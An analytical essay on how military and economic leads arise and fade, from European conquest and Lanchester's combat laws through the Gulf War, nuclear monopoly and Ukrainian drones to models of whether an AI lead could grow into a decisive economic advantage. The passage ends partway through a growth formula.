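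Jeremy Black argues the reverse, that governments first became better at raising taxes and controlling opposition, and could then afford much larger armies, mostly after 1660. Parrott and Ágoston also doubt that firearms revolutionised war on land. They find no single improvement in guns between 1450 and 1850 that suddenly made older weapons obsolete, and they cite evidence that muskets from Punjab were at least as good as those of the British East India Company. Europe did not have the largest armies either. Its major states did not permanently keep more than 100,000 soldiers until the later seventeenth century, while the Mughal emperors of India may have had 1.1 million on their payroll at the height of their power.

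War at sea changed decisively in the mid-seventeenth century, when European navies stopped relying on armed merchant ships and built specialised warships with two or three decks of heavy guns. Parrott and Ágoston consider this the nearest thing to a military revolution in the period, because a state that couldn't pay for such ships and the dockyards to maintain them was at a permanent disadvantage. China had sent huge fleets as far as East Africa in the early fifteenth century, but its rulers ended the voyages after 1433.

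The political scientist Jason Sharman rejects the military revolution theory as an explanation of European expansion in *Myths of military revolution* (2018). Large armies and new tactics defined the revolution in Europe, but expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas usually involved small forces that did not use those tactics. He argues that before the Industrial Revolution Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful non-Western rulers. His book *Empires of the Weak* (2019) adds that disease helped Europeans in the Americas, and that Asian rulers left the oceans to them because those rulers cared mainly about land.

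Part of this disagreement is about words. Hoffman's "gunpowder technology" includes training, supply and organisation as well as guns, while Sharman treats organisation and discipline as alternatives to superior weapons. Sharman is largely right that Europeans could not impose their will on the great Asian states until late, but he underrates what they could do with a few strong positions on the coast. In 1568 the Portuguese fort at Malacca, in present-day Malaysia, survived a siege by a force that outnumbered its defenders and their allies ten to one. Ships could supply and reinforce the fort.

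Such a foothold could also pay for further conquest. After the East India Company won control of Bengal in the mid-eighteenth century, it used the province's taxes to hire Indian soldiers. By the 1790s it had more revenue than any Indian state. That revenue and British control of the sea helped it defeat Mysore, one of its strongest opponents. Conquest in India had increasing returns because each new province brought in money for the next war.

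### Forces and losses in five conflicts

Hoffman supplies the troop numbers for Mexico and Peru. The other figures are common estimates, and those for the losing sides are especially rough.

| Conflict | European-led force | Opponents | Deaths in the European-led force | Opponents' deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siege of Tenochtitlan, 1521 | 904 Europeans, about 75,000 Indigenous allies | Aztec defenders, number uncertain | Dozens of Europeans or more, allied deaths unknown | Perhaps 100,000, including from hunger and disease |
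| Cajamarca, 1532 | 167 Spaniards | 5,000–6,000 Inca guards | No Spaniards | Thousands |
| First Opium War, 1839–42 | About 19,000 soldiers and sailors at most | Perhaps 200,000, spread out | 69 in combat, many more from disease | Thousands |
| Adwa, 1896 | About 17,000, including some 7,000 Eritreans | About 100,000 Ethiopians | About 6,000 | 4,000–7,000 |
| Omdurman, 1898 | About 26,000, mostly Egyptian and Sudanese | About 50,000 Sudanese | 48 | About 11,000 |

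Hernán Cortés had steel weapons, horses and guns when he first entered Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in 1519. The Aztecs still drove him out the next year and killed hundreds of his men. He returned with many more allies, above all from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, and with 13 small armed galleys. The city stood on an island in a lake, so the galleys could cut off its food and protect soldiers attacking along the narrow causeways. Smallpox had killed the Aztec ruler a few months before the siege, but it still lasted three months.

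Only about one in 84 people on Cortés's side was European, which is strong evidence for those who credit the allies with his victory. Hoffman replies that the allies joined Cortés because they could not win without him and his weapons could break through Aztec lines. This is plausible for Tlaxcala, whose soldiers had fought the Spaniards before joining them. But the Spaniards' failure in 1520 suggests they could not have won without the allies either. The Spaniards ended up in charge of the alliance partly because ships kept bringing them men and horses from the Caribbean, while no Mexican army could threaten Spain.

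Francisco Pizarro had no allies when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca. His men surprised the emperor's bodyguard, and horsemen with swords and lances did much of the killing. He was also lucky that the Incas had just finished a civil war. Their state was so centralised that holding its ruler let Pizarro extort 13 tons of silver and more than 6 tons of gold. He then had Atahualpa killed.

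Horses gave the Spaniards an enormous advantage over the Incas, but mainly on open ground. When the Incas rebelled in 1536, 190 Spaniards and their local allies held the city of Cuzco for a year against more than 100,000 soldiers. But Inca forces trapped several relief columns in narrow mountain valleys, rolled boulders down on them and killed nearly 200 Spaniards.

Three centuries later, the First Opium War began after Chinese officials destroyed opium belonging to British merchants. Britain's steamships could tow warships up rivers against the wind and current. In January 1841 British forces captured the forts at Chuenpi, near Guangzhou, killing about 280 defenders without losing anyone. They won the war in 1842 by taking Zhenjiang, where they could block the canal that carried grain to Beijing. China gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and agreed to pay 21 million silver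 dollars. Disease was a greater threat to the British than Chinese weapons were. It killed 448 soldiers on the island of Zhoushan in the second half of 1840 alone.

This late victory fits Sharman's argument, since Europeans had traded on the Chinese coast since the sixteenth century without being able to dictate terms. It also fits Hoffman's view that Europe's lead widened in the nineteenth century, when governments fought fewer wars in Europe but advanced military technology through research. We can't tell from the war alone how much of the gap came from earlier rivalry. Steam engines were first used to pump water out of mines, but navies later paid to adapt them for war.

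Modern rifles were easy to sell and carry, so a country without modern industry could buy them and remove much of a European army's advantage. Ethiopia's emperor, Menelik II, had bought tens of thousands before Italy invaded, some from Italy, which had hoped to make him a dependent ally. At Adwa, in March 1896, the Italian brigades lost contact with one another during a night march with a poor map. Menelik's army, about six times as large, defeated them one at a time. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October.

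Thirty months later at Omdurman, in Sudan, an army under the British general Herbert Kitchener killed more than 200 opponents for each man it lost. It had machine guns, artillery, gunboats on the Nile and a new railway to bring supplies across the desert. Its opponents, followers of a religious leader called the Mahdi and his successor, charged across open ground in daylight. In 1883 the same movement had wiped out an Egyptian army of about 10,000 under a British commander. That army also had modern rifles and artillery, but it had run short of water far from the Nile. European weapons were therefore most effective where the army could bring enough supplies and the enemy chose to fight in the open.

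### Why no European state won outright

Hoffman's earlier paper *Why was it Europeans who conquered the world?* (2012) calls the rivalry in Europe a "winner take all tournament". The phrase describes the fight for a particular prize, such as a province or a throne, better than the long-term result. The Habsburgs, Louis XIV and Napoleon each led the strongest power in Europe for a time, but other states formed coalitions against them and copied their methods. Britain eventually controlled about a quarter of the world's land, but France, Russia and several smaller states had empires too.

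Europeans kept their military lead over other regions partly because no European state gained lasting control of the others. In the model, a lasting winner ends the tournament, as the Tokugawa family did in Japan. If Napoleon had kept control of Europe, his successors would have had less reason to develop better weapons, and rulers elsewhere might have had time to catch up.

Japan caught up with the Western military powers. American warships forced it to open to foreign ships in the 1850s, and in 1868 reformers overthrew the Tokugawa government. The new rulers introduced conscription and a national land tax in 1873, hired European military instructors and bought British warships. In 1905, 37 years after the overthrow, Japan's navy destroyed most of a Russian fleet at Tsushima and lost only three torpedo boats.

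To win wars, states needed organization and funding as well as modern weapons. China had modern warships, including two German-built battleships, when it lost to Japan in 1894–95. But its regional fleets did not fight as one navy, and the government had not paid for enough ammunition. Japan had copied Western taxation, training and command as well as Western ships. In Hoffman's terms, its reforms reduced c, the cost of raising an army and navy, so it could compete with richer states.

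The two world wars exhausted the European empires, and most of their colonies became independent in the three decades after 1945. Hoffman describes every European state except Russia as a minor military power from then on. But colonial rule could end even where the European army was still stronger. By 1960 French forces had badly weakened the armed independence movement in Algeria, yet France left in 1962 because most French voters no longer wanted to pay for ruling a hostile population. Sharman sees a broader pattern in which European powers lost most of the wars despite winning most of the battles.

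The outcome lasted much longer where Europeans had settled in large numbers. When the United States, Argentina and Australia became independent, power passed to the settlers and their descendants. These countries account for much of Hoffman's 84%, and Indigenous peoples have not regained control of most of the land they lost.

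## When does a military lead decide a conflict, and how long does it last?

An army with a modest advantage can win a very one-sided battle. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester explained this mathematically in 1916 with his square law, which applies when every unit on each side can fire at every unit on the other.

Suppose R red soldiers fight G green soldiers. Each red soldier puts r green soldiers out of action per hour, and each green soldier puts g red soldiers out of action. In a short time t, red loses g·G·t soldiers and green loses r·R·t.

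When a number falls slightly, its square falls by about twice the number multiplied by the drop. So R² falls by 2R × g·G·t, and r·R² falls by 2·r·g·R·G·t. The same steps show that g·G² falls by exactly the same amount. The difference between them,

r·R² − g·G²,

therefore stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive, green runs out of soldiers first. Each side's fighting strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers.

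If 2,000 red soldiers fight 1,000 equally well-armed green soldiers until green is destroyed, red has √(2,000² − 1,000²), or about 1,732, survivors and loses about 268. Each green soldier would need to be four times as effective as a red one to make the fight even. Red's lead also grows during the battle. When green is down to 500 soldiers, red still has about 1,800, so the ratio has risen from 2 to 1 to 3.6 to 1.

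A larger army benefits from its numbers only if its soldiers fight together. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) gives an example in which 1,000 green soldiers, each three times as effective as a red soldier, face 2,000 red soldiers. If all the red soldiers fight at once, red wins with 1,000 left. If green can fight them in two groups of 1,000, one after the other, green wins with 577 left.

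The square law fails when soldiers can't all reach the enemy, as in hand-to-hand fighting in a narrow pass, or when they fire into an area without seeing their targets. Strength then depends on numbers rather than their square, so an army of 2,000 loses 1,000 soldiers in destroying 1,000 equal opponents. The law also leaves out terrain, surprise and the possibility that one side gives up.

The best support for Lanchester's square law comes from Iwo Jima, a small Pacific island where about 73,000 Americans fought 21,500 Japanese in 1945. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, compared several equations with the daily number of American troops in action. The square law had an R² of 0.994, where 1 is a perfect match, and it implied that each Japanese defender was about five times as effective as each attacker. But the linear law also had an R² of 0.90,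 so the battle isn't clear evidence for one equation over the others.

Other battles fit Lanchester's equations less well. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) found that none of the basic laws matched the daily data well or consistently did better than the others. *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain* (Johnson and MacKay, 2011) found that the ratio of losses in that battle did not depend significantly on the ratio of aircraft. *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (Christopher Lawrence, Dupuy Institute, 2016) lists nine tests on land battles, none of which established the square law. MacKay suggests that battles with good records tend to be a series of small engagements, which the equations don't describe. The square law explains why generals try to concentrate their forces, but it is a poor guide to who will win a war.

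### The Gulf War

The 1991 Gulf War was the high point of recent Western military dominance. A Coalition led by the United States expelled Iraq's army from Kuwait after six weeks of bombing and four days of ground fighting. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) puts the Coalition's losses at 240 of 795,000 troops, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in its 1967 victory. Estimates of Iraqi military deaths vary widely, but a common one is 20,000, which would mean more than 80 for each Coalition soldier killed. The American corps that did the heaviest fighting destroyed as many as 2,574 tanks and armoured troop carriers and lost at most 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire.

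The most accurate published forecast of Coalition casualties was three times too high, and most forecasts were more than ten times too high.

Biddle found that advanced technology could not by itself explain the result of the 1991 Gulf War, although many analysts credited it. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and the elite Republican Guard fought back. US Marines attacked in 1960s tanks without the US Army's thermal sights, yet lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in California, American units with the latest tanks regularly lost mock battles to skilled opponents whose vehicles simulated Soviet-built tanks.

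Biddle argued that technology was so effective because the Iraqis made mistakes. They put their tanks behind piles of sand, which American shells passed through and which showed attackers where to aim. They also failed to warn their main positions that an attack was coming. Bombing made the second mistake worse, because crews had learned to shelter away from their tanks.

He tested the idea with computer simulations of one battle, 73 Easting, in which the Americans had 68 armoured vehicles.

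| Simulated conditions | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As in the real battle | 2 |
| Iraqis receive a warning and dig in properly | almost 50 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but receive no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis make both mistakes, US has no thermal sights | 16 |
| Iraqis make both mistakes, US has neither thermal sights nor control of the air | 40 |
| Iraqis make both mistakes, US has its technology but advances in a strung-out column | more than 25 |

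The simulated Iraqis did little better with one mistake corrected but far better with both corrected. However, the simulation gave them American levels of skill in everything else, so the row with both corrections describes a much better army than Iraq had.

*Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Biddle, 1997) answers three replies from analysts who gave technology or air power more credit. Thomas Keaney emphasised air power, while Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts pointed to the Coalition's better awareness of the battlefield situation. Daryl Press argued that either superior skill or superior technology would have been enough. At Burqan, lightly equipped Marines defeated an Iraqi counterattack without loss. At Wadi Al Batin, Press argued, Iraqi tanks hit American ones at close range but could not penetrate their armour.

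Biddle replied that it is much easier to repel a poor attack than to attack prepared positions. At Wadi Al Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored no more than 11 hits, yet the Iraqis destroyed four American tanks by hitting them from the side or rear. Biddle better explains why the Coalition lost so few people, which is what he set out to explain, though Press may well be right that it would have won with only one of its advantages.

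If Biddle is right, a technological lead produces extreme results mainly against less skilled opponents, and they cannot catch up just by buying similar weapons. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) criticises China's military for focusing on a different lesson, that its services need to operate together.

### Winning battles without gaining control

The United States had much more firepower than its opponents in Vietnam and won most of the large battles. About 58,000 Americans died, while Vietnam's government later put communist military deaths at 1.1 million. In the Tet Offensive of 1968, communist forces attacked more than 100 towns and cities, suffered heavy losses and held none of their main targets for more than a few weeks. But the offensive persuaded many Americans that victory was not near. The last US combat troops left in 1973, and North Vietnam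 captured Saigon two years later.

Willingness to accept losses can outweigh fighting strength. Atkinson, Kress and MacKay (2019) add this willingness to Lanchester's equations in *Targeting, Deployment and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements*. In the earlier battle of 2,000 against 1,000, suppose the larger army gives up after losing 10% of its soldiers. The smaller army has lost 51% by then, so it wins if it is willing to keep fighting after losing that many. Andrew Mack argued in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975) that the weaker side is often more willing to accept losses because it is fighting for survival and the stronger side is not.

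In 2001, the United States and its Afghan allies removed the Taliban from power in about two months. The Taliban recovered, partly from bases in Pakistan, and fought for almost 20 years. The United States spent $145 billion on rebuilding the country and its security forces, according to the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction. As the last foreign troops were leaving in August 2021, the Afghan security forces collapsed and the Taliban took Kabul.

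An occupying army has to control places where it isn't fighting. It needs to know which villagers are helping the enemy, and it can learn this only if other villagers trust it to protect them after they talk. It also needs police, judges and tax collectors who will keep working after its soldiers leave. Precision weapons do little to meet these needs.

Occupation also takes many people. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual suggested at least 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants, or about 600,000 for Afghanistan's roughly 30 million people. Foreign forces numbered about 140,000 at their peak in 2011. Afghan forces added around 300,000 on paper, but commanders had invented many of those soldiers to collect their pay.

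The ratio is only a rule of thumb. In late 1945 the United States occupied Japan with about 430,000 troops, roughly 6 per 1,000 inhabitants, and faced almost no armed resistance. The emperor had told his people to accept defeat, and Japanese ministries carried out the occupiers' orders. Military victory can therefore bring political control if the defeated side's government agrees to cooperate and its people will obey it. North Vietnam and the Taliban never surrendered in this way.

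### Four years with the only atomic bombs

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. This is the clearest case of one state having a revolutionary weapon to itself, yet the United States neither disarmed the Soviet Union nor forced it out of eastern Europe.

One reason is that the United States had few bombs. David Alan Rosenberg's *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile, 1945 to 1950* (1982) lists two at the end of 1945, nine in July 1946, 13 in July 1947 and 50 in July 1948. None was ready to drop, and a team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one. In 1948, only about 30 bombers could carry them.

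The American stockpile reached about 170 atomic bombs in 1949, but American officers still doubted that it would win a war. That May, a committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. It expected up to 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30–40% of Soviet industry, but not a Soviet surrender, and it thought the Soviet army could still overrun western Europe. The United States also could not have occupied the Soviet Union, because it had cut its armed forces from 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947.

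American leaders also had moral and political objections to starting another war. President Harry Truman told his advisers in 1948 that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Some people favoured using the monopoly while it lasted, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons.

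Its atomic monopoly gave the United States little bargaining power. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin that June. The United States sent 60 bombers of the type used against Hiroshima to Britain as a warning, but these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The Americans flew food and coal into the city until Stalin lifted the blockade. The bomb may have deterred a Soviet attack on western Europe, though there is little evidence that Stalin planned one.

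These years are weaker evidence of what a state could do with hundreds of weapons and a reliable way to deliver them, because the Soviet Union tested its own bomb before the United States had both. American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet test, but Soviet scientists copied the American design using excellent information from spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

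### Why a larger arsenal stopped mattering so much

The United States stayed well ahead after 1949, and in 1960 it had about 18,600 nuclear warheads while the Soviet Union had roughly 1,600. This advantage became less useful as both countries gained a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter explained in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) that deterrence depends on the weapons that would survive an attack rather than the number a country starts with.

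Submarines made it much more likely that some of a country's nuclear weapons would survive a first strike. Suppose a country has four missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all four with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%. That leaves about a one-in-three chance that at least one survives, with enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. If the problem is finding the submarines, the attacker can't reduce that risk by building more warheads. Better detection, perhaps with the help of AI, could reduce it and so threaten deterrence.

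Political scientists disagree about whether a larger nuclear arsenal still helps in a crisis. Matthew Kroenig found in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) that the side with more warheads got its way more often, but he studied only 20 crises. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 threats in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) and found that nuclear states were no better than others at making opponents give in. Even if a larger arsenal does help a state win disputes, neither superpower could use a lead in weapons to control the other, because no state has been able to disarm a nuclear-armed rival with confidence that it would escape retaliation.

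### How quickly rivals catch up

Military leads have lasted for very different lengths of time.

| Weapon | First state to have it | Main rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship with all its main guns of one large size | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | Under 3 years |
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Modern stealth fighter | United States, December 2005 | China, 2017 | About 11 years |
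| Drones guided by fibre-optic cable, in large numbers | Russia, 2024 | Ukraine, 2025 | About a year |

The gaps measure when each rival had a weapon of the same kind, which may not have been as good.

*The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) argues that a state needs both money and the capacity to change how it recruits, trains and fights if it is to adopt a new military technology. An aircraft carrier, for instance, is expensive to build and useless without pilots, deck crews and escort ships that have practised together for years. Few navies have managed to copy the American ones. Suicide bombing costs little, but some long-established armed groups, such as the Provisional IRA, did not adopt it. Horowitz uses a group's age to measure how hard it finds such changes. Critics in an exchange published by H-Diplo | ISSF argue that a group's size would be a better measure.

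Complexity can also slow the spread of military technology. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) compares Germany's rapid answer to the British battleship HMS *Dreadnought* with China's long struggle to match American stealth fighters. A modern fighter combines an airframe, engines, sensors and software that must work together, and stolen plans don't show how to fix every problem. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the experience of engineers and technicians. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli cite the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors on how hard it is to steal knowledge that can't be written down.

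The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that governments would not need export controls and anti-proliferation treaties if the complexity of weapons were enough to stop copying. It adds that countries can buy weapons they cannot make, and many states now have cruise and ballistic missiles. HMS *Dreadnought* may also have been unusually easy to copy, because it used technology that already existed. China has since built several hundred stealth fighters and in December 2024 flew two new tailless designs. China's difficulties were clearly not permanent, although outsiders can't judge how well these aircraft would perform in war.

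Cheap drones in Ukraine are the opposite case. Small attack drones cost about $500 each and use civilian motors, cameras and batteries, many supplied by Chinese factories. In February 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research group, estimated that drones caused 60–70% of the damage to Russian equipment, although 60–80% of Ukraine's attack drones failed to reach their targets. If three out of four fail, each hit costs about $2,000, while a tank costs millions. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in January 2026 that drones had made over 80% of Ukraine's hits in the previous year, with almost 820,000 recorded on video. He had an interest in promoting the programme, but the earlier estimate also attributed most of the equipment damage to drones.

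Russia and Ukraine quickly copied each other's improvements. When radio jamming began to stop many drones, Russia fielded some that were controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable instead of by radio, and Ukraine soon did the same. In 2025 each side was building drones by the million, but neither gained a decisive advantage from them. Constant surveillance made it dangerous to gather troops and vehicles for a large attack, so even the side with more soldiers struggled to concentrate them, which is an advantage under Lanchester's law.

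The United States has copied a cheap drone, the Shahed, from Iran, a much weaker country. In December 2025 it announced that it had sent a squadron of attack drones based on the Shahed, costing about $35,000 each, to the Middle East. Russia also builds the Shahed and fires it at Ukrainian cities.

Cheap weapons still require organisational change, as Horowitz's theory predicts. Ukraine set up a separate branch of its armed forces for drones in 2024 and lets units earn points for confirmed hits and spend them on more equipment. Cheap weapons can also depend on a supplier that is hard to replace. Russian units had been using smuggled terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to communicate and guide some drones. In February 2026 SpaceX limited service in Ukraine to registered terminals, and many Russian units lost their connection.

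## Could a lead in AI grow until rivals cannot catch up?

Rivals ended several of the military leads described in the previous section by copying the leader's weapons, sometimes within a year. Economic leads usually shrink for a similar reason. Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades, partly by adopting technology already developed elsewhere. AI could break this pattern if better AI helped a country advance faster than others could copy its advances.

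*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models this possibility mathematically. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a regime in which an early AI lead keeps widening the income gap until a rival cannot restore balance. The richer side would have far more resources, but this would not automatically let it dictate to its rival. How it used those resources would depend on politics and deterrence.

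### Three gaps that feed one another

The model compares a leader and a follower, which can be countries or blocs. It tracks the gaps between them in technology (Δx, how good their AI is), deployment (Δz, how much of the economy's work AI does) and hardware (Δh, the chips, data centres and power available to run it). It measures each gap in natural logarithms, so 0 means the two sides are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means 100 times as much.

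The leader begins with a temporary head start in all three. Once that fades, the technology gap follows

yearly change in Δx = λx·Δx + β·(the deployment gap that hardware allows).

If λx is negative, the follower catches up by copying. A value of −0.14 would halve the gap in about five years. If λx is positive, better AI helps its owner build still better AI, so the gap compounds. The second term represents learning from use, and β measures how much wider deployment improves the technology.

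The deployment gap follows

yearly change in Δz = λz·Δz + ρ·Δx − τ·(Δz − Δh).

Better AI is worth using in more places, and ρ measures how strong this effect is. The follower's firms also adopt AI over time, so λz is always negative. The last term applies only when the deployment gap is larger than the hardware gap, and τ measures how strongly the hardware shortage then holds the leader back.

The hardware gap follows

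yearly change in Δh = λh·Δh + μ·Δy,

where Δy is the income gap. A richer economy can build more data centres and chip factories, which μ measures, while the follower's own construction narrows the gap through a negative λh.

The model assumes that AI can do any job a person can. When hardware is plentiful and investors quickly supply the buildings and machines to match, the income gap equals Δx + Δz. If investment is slow, the gap starts at 70% of that sum and rises toward the full sum over several years.

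### How a gap can grow although technology spreads

Sytsma finds that a lead can keep growing even if the follower is constantly copying the leader's technology (that is, if λx is negative).

Suppose hardware is plentiful. A technology gap of Δx raises the deployment gap by ρ·Δx a year, while the follower's adoption reduces it by |λz|·Δz. The two effects balance when Δz = ρ·Δx/|λz|. A deployment gap of that size then adds β·ρ·Δx/|λz| a year to the technology gap, while copying removes |λx|·Δx. The additions are larger than the losses if

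βρ > λxλz.

The left side measures how strongly better AI leads to wider use and wider use leads to better AI. The right side measures how strongly the follower catches up in both AI quality and use.

When hardware is scarce, the loop has to run through income. A technology lead makes the leader richer, the leader spends part of the money on hardware, and the hardware lets it use more AI and learn from it. With fast investment, the same reasoning gives

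βμ > λx(λh + μ).

Sytsma illustrates the model with invented values for several possible futures. In the "scaling wall", more resources no longer improve AI much, and copying is fast. In the "development flywheel", copying is also fairly fast, but use and improvement strongly reinforce each other. In the "stable gap", both forces are moderate. The table compares the two sides of each inequality. The doubling and halving times follow from the same values and apply to the log gap in the long run.

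| Scenario | Hardware plentiful | Hardware scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625, halves in about 4 years | 0.0005 against 0.06, halves in about 3 years |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04, doubles in about 1 year | 0.09 against 0.02, doubles in about 4.5 years |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225, doubles in about 5 years | 0.01 against 0.015, halves in about 32 years |

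Doubling a log gap squares the ratio between the two sides. If the leader in the development flywheel starts 20% ahead in both technology and deployment, and the log gap doubles every year, the leader is 44% ahead after one year, at about twice the follower's level after two, and at more than 300 times that level after five. This pace can't last, because with these values the deployment gap grows faster than the hardware gap. Hardware soon becomes scarce, and the log gap then takes four and a half years to double.

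The stable gap shows that a hardware shortage can protect the follower. The leader would pull steadily away if chips and power were plentiful, but when they are scarce, the gap slowly closes. It takes 32 years to halve, however, so this protection may be of little practical use. The result also depends on how much the leader reinvests. Raising the reinvestment parameter μ from 0.05 to 0.065 makes the gap grow even when hardware is scarce.

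In a fourth scenario, the "intelligence explosion", λx is +0.1, so a larger technology gap grows faster. The growth is still gradual despite the scenario's name. With these values, the log gap takes about five years to double when hardware is plentiful and three and a half when it is scarce. A strong feedback loop through ordinary use can widen the gap as fast as a weak one through AI research.

### Why half the simulations end in a hundredfold gap

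Nobody knows the real values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values chosen at random from wide ranges. Each simulation covered 20 years, with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and either fast or slow investment. He paid special attention to runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, which would require the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower's every year.

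| Head start | Gap closes, fast investment | 100-fold gap, fast investment | Gap closes, slow investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

Overall, the income gap reached 100-fold in 51% of runs and was on course to close in 21%. In the other 28%, it was growing, but too slowly to reach 100-fold in time. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed, because that depends on the feedback rather than on where the two sides start.

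Sytsma counts these 28% of runs as decisive economic advantages because their equations imply a growing gap, but after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's. A follower in that position could still do a great deal about the gap, so these runs don't fit his definition well.

The 51% depends on the range of values Sytsma chose for λx, so it should not be read as a probability. He varied λx evenly from −0.30 to +0.50, and in the roughly 62% of runs where it was positive, he had assumed in advance that better AI widens its own lead. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. Of the roughly 1,500 runs in which technology tended to spread, only 82, or about one in 18, reached a hundredfold gap. The loop through hardware and reinvestment caused 80 of these gaps, and the loop between deployment and learning caused the other two.

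The ranges for β and ρ also favour a growing gap. Both are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, though Sytsma says there is no evidence from which to estimate them. The gap grows when βρ exceeds λxλz, which is only 0.30 × 0.36 = 0.108 even with the fastest copying he allows. The chance that two random numbers between 0 and 1 have a product above c is 1 − c + c·ln(c), so the chance of a growing gap is 65% with the fastest copying and 85% with λx and λz in the middle of their negative ranges. If β and ρ ran from 0 to 0.2, which would be just as easy to defend, these chances would fall to zero and about 1%.

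His reason for letting λx go as high as 0.5 is also weak. He assumes that automated research makes AI software improve four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the economy, and that a quarter of the extra progress stays with the leader. This gives an extra 0.53 a year, which he rounds down. But the 0.53 is added to the log gap each year when only the leader has automated its research, whereas λx multiplies the gap in the equation. A value of 0.5 therefore adds very little while the gap is small and a lot once it is large.

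Even so, the two inequalities show that fast copying doesn't guarantee catching up, and they identify what someone would have to measure to find out whether a follower will. Sytsma warns against treating the results as forecasts, and notes that if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, some of the gaps that grow forever in his model would stop growing, though perhaps only once they were very large. The model leaves out trade in goods, alliances and failures to control AI. He does relax the assumption that AI can replace people completely, and finds that this changes how fast the income gap grows but doesn't rule out a decisive advantage.

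### Acting after the gap has opened

Sytsma then repeated the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap, but let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and other inputs. Under "ecosystem containment", it limits the spread of the leader's AI in other countries, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The table shows how often each policy kept the gap below a hundredfold for the rest of the 20 years.

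| Policy | Strength | AI lead feeds itself | Other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When medium-strength denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 0.9 years in the first group and 4.9 years in the second. The second group contains only about 80 runs, so its percentages are rough.

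In Sytsma's simulation, denial fails to stop a self-reinforcing lead largely because he assumes it has a small effect. Medium-strength denial lowers λx by 0.04, so a run that starts with λx at 0.30 continues at 0.26, and the lead keeps reinforcing itself. He did not model a policy that stopped the leader's research for a year, which could have had a different result. The simulation also does not show whether real export controls could reduce learning from deployment by 20%, as medium-strength denial is assumed to do.

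Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. For self-feeding leads, strong denial works better when it starts sooner, and early strong denial prevents a hundredfold gap about a quarter of the time. In the other runs, strength also matters a great deal. Strong denial at a fivefold gap works three times as often as weak denial at the same point, and he finds that starting strong denial earlier makes relatively little difference.

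A follower must also control something the leader needs. The Netherlands could withhold ASML's lithography machines from an AI leader that still depended on them, but most countries have nothing comparable, and a leader with five times their income would be trying to replace whatever they had.

### One country outgrowing the rest

Tom Davidson raises a similar possibility with a simpler argument in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he describes as speculative. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Davidson asks whether the leading country could gain what Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone.

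Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially. If two countries both grow 2% a year, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. Davidson expects growth to speed up once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, because an economy can then use its output to make more workers, which produce more output. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect a large acceleration.

He represents accelerating growth with the formula

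Y(t) = Y0/(1 − k·Y0·t),

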